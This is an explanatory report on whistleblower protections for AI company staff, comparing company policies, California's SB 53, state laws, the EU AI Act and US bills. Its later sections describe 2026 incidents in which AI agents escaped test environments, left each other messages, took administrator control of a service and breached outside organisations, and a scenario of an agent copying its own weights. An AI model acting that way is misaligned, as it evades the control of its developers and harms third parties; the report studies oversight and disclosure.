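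xAI had published less about reporting than OpenAI. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index of July 2025, which covered all five of these companies and two Chinese ones, found that only OpenAI had published its whole whistleblowing policy. Drew, in *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy*, suggested that the two leaders' example could put pressure on the others. New laws may have mattered as much as example, since California's protections for AI whistleblowers took effect on 1 January 2026, less than two weeks before the date on OpenAI's new policy.

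### Grading policies from outside

Outsiders can read a policy but rarely see how a company handles reports, so most grades measure what companies publish or claim. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025) recorded which companies had published their rules. Its companion survey, *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), asked whether policies covered safety concerns that broke no company rule, pressure to suppress such concerns, and misleading statements to regulators or outside evaluators. Four companies answered that they protected anyone who reported in good faith or with reasonable cause, even if the person was not certain. These are the right questions for someone worried about a lawful danger, but the answers are the companies' own accounts of their policies.

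AIWI rates a company's transparency at level 0 if the company only says it has a policy, promises not to retaliate and gives a contact address, because nobody can evaluate the system from that. To reach level 1, it must publish the full policy, define who and what it covers, and explain how investigations and appeals work, with time limits. The company must also publish most of the underlying rules, since employees can't report a breach of a rule they haven't seen.

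AIWI warns that its ratings do not measure the quality of a company's reporting system or its past treatment of whistleblowers. They do cover whether companies publish outcomes. Publishing them would help outsiders more than another promise of protection. If a company disclosed how many safety reports it received, how long it took to investigate them and how many it upheld, readers could better tell whether staff trust and use its hotline.

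In January 2026, AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* called OpenAI's policy the most comprehensive among frontier AI companies. The assessment was preliminary. AIWI and a group of experts had also reviewed the 2024 version and sent OpenAI their criticisms, so AIWI was partly judging how well OpenAI had followed its advice. A good written policy does not guarantee that whistleblowers are treated well. In October 2026, twenty members of Congress asked Altman to protect OpenAI's whistleblowers, according to Constantin's *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (2026).

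In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the safety frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria drawn partly from aviation, nuclear power and finance. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. Many commitments were so vague that outsiders could not tell whether a company had kept them. An employee may have the same problem, including under Anthropic's narrower policy. If a framework promises safeguards "as appropriate", she can think them dangerously weak and still be unable to identify a breach to report.

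AIWI runs a service called Third Opinion for employees who are unsure about a danger and want advice before they report anything. An insider can anonymously ask outside experts a question, worded so that it reveals no confidential information. The experts can help the insider find out whether a worrying result is normal, but they can't check the result itself because they never see it.

### Hiding a reporter from her employer

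Anonymity can fail even if nobody leaks the reporter's name. Suppose only three engineers know that a model failed a safety test, and one of them tells an outside auditor in confidence. When the auditor arrives a week later to inspect the company, its managers can guess that one of the three reported the failure.

In July 2026, Richter and Kusner proposed in *Plausible Deniability Guarantees for Whistleblowers* that auditors choose whom to inspect partly at random. Companies would then face some audits that no report had caused, and any employee could plausibly say that the audit of her company was one of those. Richter and Kusner designed the method to work even if the company knows how the auditor makes decisions, sees every choice of target, and knows about every report except the one it is trying to detect.

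The guarantee compares two situations that are identical except that the employee files one report in the first and stays silent in the second. For any set *A* of possible audit histories, the auditor must ensure that:

> probability of A with the report ≤ probability of A without it + δ

The condition must also hold with the two situations swapped. It is a form of differential privacy, a mathematical standard for limiting what published results reveal about one person's data. The number δ (delta) is the most that one report may change the probability of anything the company sees, so a smaller δ gives the employee more protection.

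Richter and Kusner then calculated how much the audits can help the company guess whether she reported. If π is the probability that it gave to this beforehand, then:

> improvement in the company's accuracy ≤ δ × the smaller of π and 1 − π

Suppose δ is 0.10 and the company starts with no idea whether she reported, so π is 0.5 and a guess is right half the time. The auditor might have a 20 per cent chance of inspecting the company if she stays silent and a 30 per cent chance if she reports, the largest gap allowed. A manager who blames her only after an inspection will be right in 30 per cent of the cases in which she reported and 80 per cent of those in which she didn't. That averages 55 per cent, only five points better than guessing.

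This limit applies to accuracy over all cases, but the manager may be more confident in a particular case. In this example, the probability that she reported, given an inspection, is 0.30 ÷ (0.30 + 0.20), or 60 per cent. A manager who wants to get rid of her may not need better evidence. Each further report weakens her protection. If she files three, the limit on the company's accuracy rises from 55 to 65 per cent.

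An auditor could meet the guarantee with randomised response, which means usually ignoring the reports and picking a target at random. Richter and Kusner proved that this is hardly better than always ignoring the reports. With 50 possible targets, a random choice finds the one with the most reports 2 per cent of the time, and randomised response with δ at 0.10 finds it at most 12 per cent of the time.

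Their alternative keeps a running count of reports about each target and adds random noise to it. The auditor inspects the target with the highest noisy count, then resets that count to zero. The noise usually doesn't hide a large lead in the true number of reports, so the auditor still responds when many complaints build up about one target. In a simulation with 50 targets and 1,000 decisions, the method performed nearly as well as always inspecting the target with the most reports, and much better than randomised response.

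It works less well for a lone engineer. By their formulas, with δ at 0.10 and 100 decisions since the last inspection, the noise in each count has a standard deviation of about ten reports. An auditor choosing between two targets will pick one that leads by 30 reports about 98 per cent of the time, but one that leads by three only about 58 per cent of the time. Better mathematics can't remove this problem, because the guarantee prevents a single report from raising the chance of an inspection by more than ten percentage points. When only one person knows about a possible catastrophe, the auditor may have to choose between protecting her and acting on her warning. The auditor could reasonably ask her first how much risk of exposure she will accept.

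The guarantee also depends on the auditor keeping the reports secret, and it covers only the choice of whom to inspect. An inspector who asks for one particular test result on arrival gives the company a clue that adding noise cannot hide. Richter and Kusner acknowledge this, along with the danger that computer access logs or other evidence will identify the reporter. They had no data from real audits. An auditor using their method on AI companies would also need the power to inspect a company without a complaint, because those inspections make the reporter's denial believable.

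## Whistleblower laws written for AI, 2025 and 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic can withdraw their own reporting policies, but California has given some of their employees rights that the companies cannot take away. Members of Congress have proposed similar rights nationwide. These laws and bills differ most in how they treat an employee who warns of a danger that doesn't involve breaking the law.

### Who counts as a covered employee in California

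California enacted the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) in September 2025. It applies to any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. In January 2026, *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis from the legal research institute LawAI, named only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known to have passed that threshold. The list has probably grown since, but companies seldom publish how much computing they use, so an employee may know better than outsiders whether the Act applies to her employer.

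Any employee in California may report a suspected breach of the law, which now includes SB 53, but only a "covered employee" may report a danger that breaks no law. The state's Labor Code, as published by FindLaw, defines a covered employee as someone "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Such incidents include harm that follows the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and loss of control of a model that causes injury or death. Another is a model deceiving its developer to evade its controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that the risk of catastrophe has materially increased.

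LawAI points out that this definition could cover everyone who works on information security, since they all help prevent the theft of weights, or only the few specialists who deal with catastrophic risks. An engineer who builds a model but does not test its safety might not learn whether it covers her until the company has dismissed her and she has sued.

Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, a campaign group, had supported an early draft because it protected a wider range of people. In *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, she told the San Francisco Public Press that the final text had been "winnowed down" to certain people and certain threats. LawAI sees one advantage in limiting who is protected, because the employees still covered are probably the best placed to judge a risk and their reports should be better informed.

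The Act requires a developer to tell covered employees about their rights, either with a permanent workplace notice or in writing at least once a year. If the developer sends individual notices, an employee who receives one can infer that the developer considers her covered. That view would not bind a court, but the developer would find it awkward to argue the opposite later.

### More than 50 people in a single incident

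A covered employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety, and the danger must result from a catastrophic risk. SB 53 defines that as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of these things:

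- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user.

LawAI objects that the law would not protect an employee who expects 49 deaths. But it counts deaths and serious injuries together, so 49 deaths and two serious injuries would be enough. A model that killed hundreds of people in separate accidents would not meet the definition, nor would a cyberattack that a person directed from start to finish. The definition also excludes risks from information that people can already find elsewhere and from lawful federal government activity.

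The employee may report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. LawAI doubts that "federal authority" includes members of Congress. The Act does not explicitly protect a warning to a newspaper, even when the danger is imminent.

A developer may not "make, adopt, enforce, or enter into" a contract that prevents these reports, according to the operative section published by FindLaw. As with the SEC's Rule 21F-17, a company can break the ban with a clause it never enforces. The ban protects only covered employees who report to the listed recipients, so the rest of a confidentiality agreement remains in force.

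Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also run an anonymous internal reporting process. They have to update the person who reported every month, and share reports and responses every quarter with all officers and directors except those accused in the report. This would keep a manager from quietly shelving a complaint. An employee may use the process if she believes in good faith that there is a danger, but she is protected from retaliation only if she has reasonable cause for that belief. LawAI notes that someone with a sincere but poorly supported worry could use the process correctly and still have no claim under the new section if the company identified and punished her.

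An employee who sues must show that her report contributed to the company's decision to punish her. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished her even without the report. A judge may order temporary relief once there is reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law, and must consider whether the company's conduct would frighten other employees. An appeal does not suspend the order. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* criticizes the Act for lacking a proper set of remedies and a time limit for claims. The section's last clause partly addresses this by keeping the remedies in the state's other laws available, including damages.

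The state's penalty for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, compared with up to $1 million for other breaches of SB 53. A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in $10,000 in less than eleven minutes.

### When a company's promise becomes law

SB 53 may help employees more by changing what counts as illegal. OpenAI's 2023 safety pledge to the White House was voluntary, but SB 53 now requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. The law also forbids them from making materially false or misleading statements about those risks. Any employee, covered or not, may report a breach of these rules to the government.

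The protection depends on what a company commits to in its framework. Many of the commitments that Stelling and her colleagues examined were vague, which leaves staff with little to report. SB 53 may even encourage vague commitments, since precise ones are easier to break.

A report that a company broke a promise is also more likely to lead to action than a report of a danger that breaks no law. LawAI observes that the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene unless a company has broken the law, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over such risks. The state's Office of Emergency Services receives companies' incident reports but has no clear power to make them change anything. The attorney general may therefore be unable to act on a covered employee's warning, even though the employee can't lose her job for giving it.

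### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, regulates frontier AI developers but has no whistleblower section like California's. Employees there rely on section 740 of the state's Labor Law, which protects anyone who reasonably believes that an employer's practice poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. LawAI notes that a serious danger to one person is enough. The law also covers contractors. Workers may report to a supervisor or a public body, but they must normally make a good-faith effort to tell the employer before going to a public body. They can skip that step in some cases, such as when the danger is imminent and serious.

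Illinois also has a frontier safety law, SB 315. Since January 2025, the state's general Whistleblower Act has protected employees who believe in good faith that an employer's practice poses a substantial and specific danger to staff or the public. So New York is not quite the only exception that Sayidali and colleagues describe. In both states, a general law protects more people and covers a wider range of dangers than California's AI-specific section.

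The European Union's AI Act applies the 2019 whistleblower directive to breaches of the Act. The directive protects employees, contractors, job applicants and former staff, and covers retaliation against their relatives who work in the same field. California doesn't protect relatives, which LawAI thinks matters in the San Francisco Bay Area, where both members of a couple often work in AI.

In November 2025 the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises the developers of general-purpose models, opened an online tool for reports from insiders. They can write in any official EU language and remain anonymous while answering the office's follow-up questions. The office has staff who specialise in these models and the power to investigate them. American employees still have no such authority to report to.

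But an employee's report still has to concern a breach. In 2026 the EU's "Omnibus" amendments postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, so employees can't report breaches of those rules until then. The Act already requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks.

### Grassley's bill and its unusual condition

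The broadest protection under discussion in Washington is the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, or S. 1792. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it on 15 May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats, according to U.S. Senate records. It would cover current and former employees and independent contractors at any company, not just frontier AI developers. They could report:

- a violation of federal law in the development, deployment or use of AI
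- a "failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security
- a security weakness that could let somebody acquire state-of-the-art AI by theft or other means.

The person would need only a reasonable belief, and could tell a supervisor, a colleague with authority to deal with the problem, a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the attorney general or any member of Congress. No contract could waive these rights or force her into arbitration first.

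Someone who suffered retaliation would complain to the Department of Labor. If the department had not decided within 180 days, she could ask for a jury trial in federal court. If she won, she would get her job back, double back pay with interest, compensation and her legal costs.

S. 1792 may give employees only 90 days to complain to the Department of Labor, which they must do before they can sue. The bill borrows its complaint procedure from an aviation law with that deadline. An employee who waited four months might therefore lose her case, even though the bill's limits for filing a lawsuit are three, six and ten years, depending on when she learned the facts. Congress could prevent this by writing a longer complaint deadline into the bill.

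The words "failure to appropriately respond" have attracted the most criticism. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, call them unprecedented in federal whistleblower law. An employee would have to show that a danger existed and that the company had handled it badly, while the company could cite any response, however superficial, as a defence. The bill does not define an appropriate response, so courts might need years to settle what it means. Gitau and colleagues accept that the wording may have been an innocent drafting choice, but they want Congress to delete it.

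Some version of the condition may be worth keeping, because it gives a company the chance to fix a fault before the government gets involved. But the bill applies the same condition to reports made inside the company. The first person to notice a danger can't say that managers responded badly, because the managers don't know about it yet. Read literally, the bill might not protect the most useful report, an early warning to a manager.

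Gitau and colleagues also want a ban on discouraging people from reporting, modelled on Rule 21F-17. S. 1792 would stop a company from enforcing a silence clause against someone who made a protected report, but would not penalise it for asking employees to sign one. The bill would therefore do little about agreements that deter people who never test them in court, as OpenAI's exit papers did.

### Where the bills stand

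Grassley's bill went to the Senate Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions. In late September 2026 he tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. The bill was still pending on 5 November, when Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) appeared.

In June, Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons had also offered a nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defence authorisation bill, which Congress almost always passes. Sayidali and colleagues thought this was the proposal's best chance of a vote. The Congressional Record (2026) lists it as number 6115, one of more than 230 amendments submitted on 24 June and "ordered to lie on the table", which means senators could call them up later. Most amendments on such a list never get a vote. Sayidali and colleagues praise the amendment for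 adding contractors, although S. 1792 already covered them.

The third proposal began as a section on retaliation against AI whistleblowers in a much larger bill, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. U.S. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the bill on 4 June 2026. According to the employment law firm Fisher Phillips' *Congress Proposes First Comprehensive Federal AI Framework*, the section would protect employees and contractors who report "AI violations" at any employer. The draft defines these as violations of federal law or regulations on the development, deployment or operation of AI. Unlike Grassley's definition, this one excludes dangers that break no law. Obernolte also co-sponsors the House version of Grassley's bill, so he presumably does not object to the wider definition.

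Obernolte and Trahan later split the draft into separate bills. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the safety rules went into the FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July. Saxena lists safety plans, incident reports and outside verification among the act's requirements, but not whistleblower protection. Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and said the bills could be recombined in time for a vote in December.

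### What a federal override would remove

The Great American AI Act would also override state laws on how companies build AI models. The override would expire after three years unless Congress renewed it. Representative Erin Houchin, a co-sponsor, argued in FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* that fifty different state laws would make it harder for American companies to compete. Critics cited in Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal* objected that states would lose the ability to pass stronger safety rules.

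Whistleblowers would lose different protections in different states. The draft would leave generally applicable laws in place, so New York's section 740 and the Illinois Whistleblower Act should survive. California's section for covered employees is much more vulnerable because it applies only to frontier AI developers. Trahan's office told Saxena that the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized". California could argue that its whistleblower section regulates employment rather than model development, but a court might disagree.

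Even a state law that survived a federal override could protect less than before. California's general whistleblower statute lets any employee report a breach of law, including a false statement that SB 53 forbids. If Congress cancelled SB 53's rules, the same statement might no longer be a breach. New federal rules could restore that protection, because the state statute also covers breaches of federal law. But they would not replace California's protection for warnings about dangers that break no law unless Congress added a provision like the one in Senator Grassley's bill, S. 1792. That bill has no clause overriding state law, and in December 2025 a coalition of whistleblower groups wrote to support it and oppose a federal override.

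An override could benefit employees if Congress paired it with strong federal protection, because their rights would no longer depend on which office they worked in. As drafted, it would take a right away from safety staff in California and give them in return a federal right to report violations of federal law, but California's general statute already protects such reports.

### The laws and bills compared

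| Law or bill | Who may report | What they may report | To whom | Silence clauses | Remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 (in force) | Staff responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents; all employees for breaches of law | With reasonable cause, a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | Attorney general, federal authority, certain people in the company | A company may not make or enforce one that blocks these reports | Damages, court orders, legal fees |
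| New York, section 740 (in force) | Employees, former employees, contractors | With reasonable belief, a substantial and specific danger or a breach of law | Supervisor or public body, usually after trying to tell the employer | No express rule | Reinstatement, lost pay, punitive damages in some cases |
| Illinois, Whistleblower Act (in force) | Employees | With good-faith belief, a substantial and specific danger or a breach of law | Supervisors, government agencies | No policy may block reports to government | Reinstatement, back pay, damages |
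| EU, AI Act and directive (in force) | Employees, contractors, applicants, former staff | With reasonable grounds, a breach of the AI Act | Employer, national authority, AI Office; the public in some cases | No agreement may waive the rights | Set by national law; the employer must justify its action |
| US, S. 1792 and the defence amendment (proposed) | Employees, former employees, contractors | With reasonable belief, a breach of federal law, a failure to respond to a danger, or a security weakness | Supervisor, regulator, law enforcement, Congress | No agreement may waive the rights | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages |
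| US, Great American AI Act (draft) | Employees and contractors | With reasonable belief, a breach of federal law on AI | People inside and outside the company | No forced arbitration | Protection against retaliation |

### The engineer and the 5 per cent risk

Suppose an engineer works on an AI agent that her company uses only internally. After a series of tests, she thinks there is a 25 per cent chance that the agent will escape its test environment within a year, and a 20 per cent chance that an escape would cause mass harm:

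> chance of mass harm = 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.05

The company has broken no law, and she has not told anyone yet.

She needs good grounds for believing that a 5 per cent danger exists, but none of the laws that protect warnings of danger requires her to think disaster is more likely than not. Her tests support the first number, and so does the July 2026 incident in which an OpenAI model reached Hugging Face's systems. The second number depends mostly on her judgement. To satisfy a court applying the factors from *Chambers*, her report should contain the test results and explain step by step how an escaped agent could kill people.

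California's SB 53 lists an agent evading its developer's control as one of three kinds of event in its definition of catastrophic risk. If an employee sees a 5 per cent chance of an escape that would kill 1,000 people, the harm is large enough, and the main question is whether the risk is "material". SB 53 gives no percentage for this and does not multiply the harm by its probability. A 5 per cent chance of 1,000 deaths and the certainty of 50 deaths both average 50 deaths, but only the first could qualify, assuming nobody else is seriously injured, because the threshold is more than 50 people killed or seriously injured.

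Whether she is protected could depend on her job. If she works on the safety team, she can probably go to the attorney general. If she only builds the agent, she may not be a covered employee, and California's general law won't protect her because the company has broken no rule. A contractor doing the same work would have no protection under either law.

She would have a good claim in both New York and Illinois, since neither state requires 50 victims or a particular job. In New York she should tell her employer first unless the danger is imminent and serious. An escape that might happen at any time within a year is hard to call imminent, so it would be safer to raise it with a manager in writing.

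**The European Union.** The directive would probably not protect her, because she would have no breach to report. The AI Act's preamble also suggests that its rules for general-purpose models do not apply to a model used only for internal processes, if those processes are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. National law might still help her, because some member states give whistleblowers more protection than the directive requires.

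**Grassley's bill and the defence amendment.** Suppose an employee notices test results showing that an AI agent can escape its test environment. If managers had seen the results and done nothing, she could reasonably believe that they had failed to respond. If she were the first to notice, she might not be protected yet. She would do better to rely on the bill's third category, which applies regardless of how the company responded. An agent that can escape might copy its own weights to an outside server, where someone else could acquire them, and that would make the weak test environment a security weakness. This category would not help her if the agent could only send commands to other computers and had no access to its weights.

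**The Great American AI Act.** As Fisher Phillips describes the Act's definition, the whistleblower would have nothing to report, because no federal law forbids what the company is doing.

So the same warning could be protected in New York City and unprotected in San Francisco, where far more frontier AI researchers work. A researcher could improve her position by reporting to a manager in writing and keeping a dated copy, as far as company rules allow. If the manager did nothing, she would have evidence of a failure to respond under Grassley's bill. But she would also have identified herself to the people with the most reason to punish her.

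### Is the Californian threshold too high?

A high threshold has some advantages. It keeps the attorney general's attention on the worst dangers, and it matches the rest of SB 53, which regulates only catastrophic risks. Mistaken warnings are also especially common when the danger is rare.

But those are reasons to require good evidence, and the number of victims is a poor measure of that. An engineer may have a repeatable test showing that an agent escapes but be unable to tell whether it would harm 20 people or 2,000, while a colleague with no test could describe a disaster that kills more than 50. The threshold therefore favours whoever makes the more dramatic prediction. The "substantial and specific danger" standard reduces this problem, because courts weigh probability together with severity.

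### Contractors and outside evaluators

California's exclusion of contractors is hard to justify, because AI companies often hire them to attack models to find flaws and to evaluate safety. LawAI suggests that someone who works full-time for one company on a long contract could argue that she counts as an employee. She would have to win that argument before a court considered the rest of her case.

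Grassley's bill covers contractors but probably not the staff of third-party evaluators such as METR. A researcher at an evaluator may discover that a developer reported only its favourable results. The developer is not her employer under the bill, because she works for the evaluator, which often has an unpaid partnership with the developer. Gitau and colleagues propose protecting anyone given access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement.

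They compare this with the early years of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. The Department of Labor dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 whistleblower complaints, many because the employee worked for a private subsidiary of a listed company. Congress extended the law to subsidiaries in 2010, and in 2014 the Supreme Court ruled that it also covered employees of a listed company's contractors.

A developer would usually punish an outside evaluator by ending its access to future models, which reinstatement and back pay would not restore. Giving every outside tester a right to sue might also lead developers to invite fewer of them. The FRONTIER Act's requirement for independent verification would reduce this second problem, because developers could not simply stop using outsiders.

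### Money, visas and rewards

Double back pay is generous for most employees but may not be for researchers who earn much of their income in equity. Gitau and colleagues want the bill to mention equity explicitly, since courts have not settled how to treat unvested shares. The bill does forbid discrimination in the terms of "post-employment", which might cover a threat like OpenAI's to exclude former staff from equity sales.

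S. 1792 does not mention immigration status. A worker on an H-1B visa, the usual permit for foreign specialists in the United States, generally has up to 60 days after losing a job to find another sponsor, change status or leave. Under the bill, she could have to wait 180 days before suing. The aviation procedure lets the Department of Labor order temporary reinstatement sooner, but only after an investigation.

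Gitau and colleagues also propose fines of up to 1 per cent of a company's worldwide revenue for each violation. For a company with revenue of $5 billion, the maximum would be $50 million, which is 5,000 times California's maximum penalty. Such a fine would punish retaliation even when the danger was legal.

Neither SB 53 nor S. 1792 pays whistleblowers a reward. Evidence from fraud cases suggests that rewards bring in more good reports, but the SEC's model would not transfer easily. The SEC pays whistleblowers a share of the penalties it collects, and a danger that breaks no law produces no penalty. Congress would have to set a fixed payment and decide who judges whether a warning deserves it. That judgment would be hard if the company fixed the fault, because nobody could be sure that a disaster would otherwise have happened.

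### Classified work

California's law excludes risks from lawful federal government activity, which could leave an engineer who is worried about a military system unprotected. Grassley's bill has no such exclusion, but it protects only a "lawful act" of reporting. Giving classified test results to a congressional aide who lacks the right clearance would not be lawful, and the bill does not specify which officials could receive them instead.

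Some of these engineers may already have protection. Gitau and colleagues point to section 4712 of Title 41, which protects employees of federal contractors who report, among other things, a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Many frontier AI developers have government contracts. However, the law has exceptions for intelligence agencies, and a company could argue that a danger in its internal research was unrelated to a contract.

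In May 2026, the House version of the defence bill also proposed a programme for reporting AI incidents within the Department of Defense. The programme would include protected disclosures, according to *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026), though the details were vague. Such a programme could give people on secret projects someone with the right clearance to report to. It would work badly if the office receiving the reports also had to deliver the system on time.

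### The burden of false alarms

S. 1792 has some defences against mistaken and self-interested reports. The employee's belief must be reasonable, and the employer can still dismiss someone if it proves that it would have done so without the report. The aviation procedure allows the Department of Labor to make an employee who brings a frivolous complaint pay up to $1,000 of the employer's legal fees. That amount would not discourage someone with a serious concern, but it may not deter a well-paid opportunist either.

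Gitau and colleagues would shift the balance further towards employees by having courts presume that any punishment within 90 days of a report is retaliation unless the employer shows otherwise. An employee who expected to lose her job could exploit this by making a report first. But companies control most of the evidence about why they dismiss people, and a company that had documented an employee's poor performance should be able to rebut the presumption.

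False alarms do the least damage when the recipient can test them quickly. LawAI wants California's attorney general and Office of Emergency Services to have access to specialists who can evaluate catastrophic AI risks. Without such specialists, an office that received the engineer's results could not tell whether she had found a dangerous agent or made a mistake in her test, and might treat both cases the same way.

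## Research held back and incidents disclosed late at AI companies, 2023 to 2026

Whistleblower laws matter most when a company would not report a danger itself. Since 2023, former directors and employees have accused OpenAI of withholding information from its board and the public. Many of those disputes depend on what was said in private. In 2026, AI agents, models that carry out tasks on computers by themselves, got into other organisations' systems during tests and training. These incidents are easier to check because documents show when some of the people involved found out.

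### A theft that OpenAI did not report

Early in 2023 a hacker entered OpenAI's internal messaging system and copied details of the company's technology from a forum where staff discussed their work. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models. According to The New York Times, which revealed the theft in July 2024, executives told the staff and the board in April 2023 but decided not to tell the public, because the hacker had taken nothing about customers or partners. The executives, who believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government, did not tell the FBI either.

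The FBI was better placed than OpenAI to test that belief, but it could not investigate because it had not heard about the theft. Leopold Aschenbrenner, then an OpenAI researcher, later sent the board a memo arguing that the company was doing too little to stop foreign governments from stealing its secrets. OpenAI dismissed him in 2024, which he said was politically motivated. The company replied that his security concerns had not led to the dismissal, and that it had dealt with the intrusion and told the board about it before he joined.

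OpenAI deliberately kept the theft from the public for more than a year. Outsiders still don't know what the hacker copied, so they can't tell whether OpenAI concealed a danger.

### What the former board says it was not told

Helen Toner was one of the directors who voted to dismiss Sam Altman in November 2023. In May 2024 she said on the podcast *The TED AI Show* that he had withheld information from the board for years and had sometimes lied to it. She said the directors learned from Twitter that OpenAI had released ChatGPT, and that Altman had not told them he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invests in other companies. She also said he had repeatedly given them inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, so they could not tell how well those processes worked.

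The claim about safety processes is the most serious, because a board can't delay a risky release if it believes the checks are complete. Keach Hagey's biography of Altman, *The Optimist* (2025), gives an example. Altman told the board that OpenAI and Microsoft's joint safety panel had approved three additions to GPT-4. Toner asked for the paperwork and found the panel had approved only one.

Altman said he significantly disagreed with Toner's recollection. Bret Taylor, who became chairman after the dismissal, pointed to a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which had concluded that the old board did not act out of concern about product safety, the pace of development or the company's statements to investors and customers. That conclusion concerns the directors' motives and does not settle whether Altman had told them the truth. OpenAI published only a summary of the review. Toner's ChatGPT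 example is weaker than the others, since OpenAI had expected little from what it called a research preview, and failing to mention it may have been a misjudgement.

### Research that staff found hard to publish

Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on its readiness for more advanced AI, left in October 2024. He wrote that the company's limits on what he could publish had become too much, though he thought some limits were reasonable. Tom Cunningham, an OpenAI economist, left in September 2025. That December, Wired reported that his parting message to colleagues described a tension in the economic research team between analyzing rigorously and advocating for the company. Other people told Wired that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish findings about economic harm.

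After Cunningham left, OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, told staff that the company should not avoid hard subjects but, as the company putting AI into the world, should build solutions as well as describe problems. A spokesman said the company had widened its economic research since hiring its first chief economist in 2024.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its review of papers, and that one employee claimed the company had blocked a paper on weaknesses in ChatGPT. A person close to the company denied that it blocks security research, and said researchers must give the maker of a flawed product time to fix it before publishing.

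A company may decline to publish a study without hiding a danger, especially if a university could do the same work. The concern is greater when the study relies on data that only the company holds, such as records of how customers use its models. The accounts of these former employees support the claim that company review makes some subjects harder to write about, but none of them has identified a finished result about a catastrophic risk that an employer suppressed.

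### When the agents got out, and who knew

None of the 2026 incidents below is known to have injured anyone. They matter because a company that is slow to notice or report a harmless escape might be just as slow with a dangerous one. OpenAI dated the attack on Hugging Face in its technical report of 26 August. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructed the Australian case from almost 100 pages of official emails and texts.

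| Incident | When it happened | When the company knew | When it told those affected | When the public learned | Who disclosed first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 11–13 July | 19–20 July | 20 July | 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July | Hugging Face |
| Medicare statistics portal (OpenAI) | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September | Australian government |
| DseWiki, a German-language site (OpenAI) | May–June | Weeks before 4 September, according to insiders | Unclear | 4 September | Outside researchers |
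| US government sites (OpenAI) | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | 25 September | OpenAI and outside researchers, on the same day |
| Three organisations (Anthropic) | From April | Unclear | Unclear | 30 July | Anthropic |

Counted from the start of each incident, the intervals are:

| Incident | Until the company knew | From knowing to telling those affected | Until the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|
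| Hugging Face | 8 days | 1 day | 5 days; 10 for OpenAI's role |
| Medicare portal | Up to 54 days | At least 29 days | 97 days |
| DseWiki | Unclear | Unclear | 96 to 126 days |
| Anthropic's three breaches | Unclear | Unclear | 91 to 120 days |

The ranges are for incidents whose starting month is known but not the day. The Medicare dates are Australian. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* dates the breach to 18 June, the date in San Francisco, and the email to 10 September, the date in Australia. The gap was 83 days in either time zone.

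### Hugging Face: missed signals

The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, an opinion article written after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Koch (2026) criticised the company for disclosing its role only after Hugging Face's announcement. OpenAI did disclose its role later, but it says it first noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and told Hugging Face the next day, once it had made the connection.

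OpenAI had missed earlier chances to notice the problem. In late May, one of its teams saw agents leaving one another messages on a service meant to supply them with software, and reaching the internet when they should not have. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to a cybersecurity test whose agents were using the service in the same way. On-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, OpenAI discovered that agents had taken administrator control of the service, and shut it down. Testing resumed on 7 July, and the next day agents reached the internet through another flaw.

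According to OpenAI's report, the leaders responsible for incident response had not understood the significance of the agents' messages. This resembles the structural secrecy that Diane Vaughan described at NASA. The leaders' ignorance was avoidable, but on this evidence it was not concealment.

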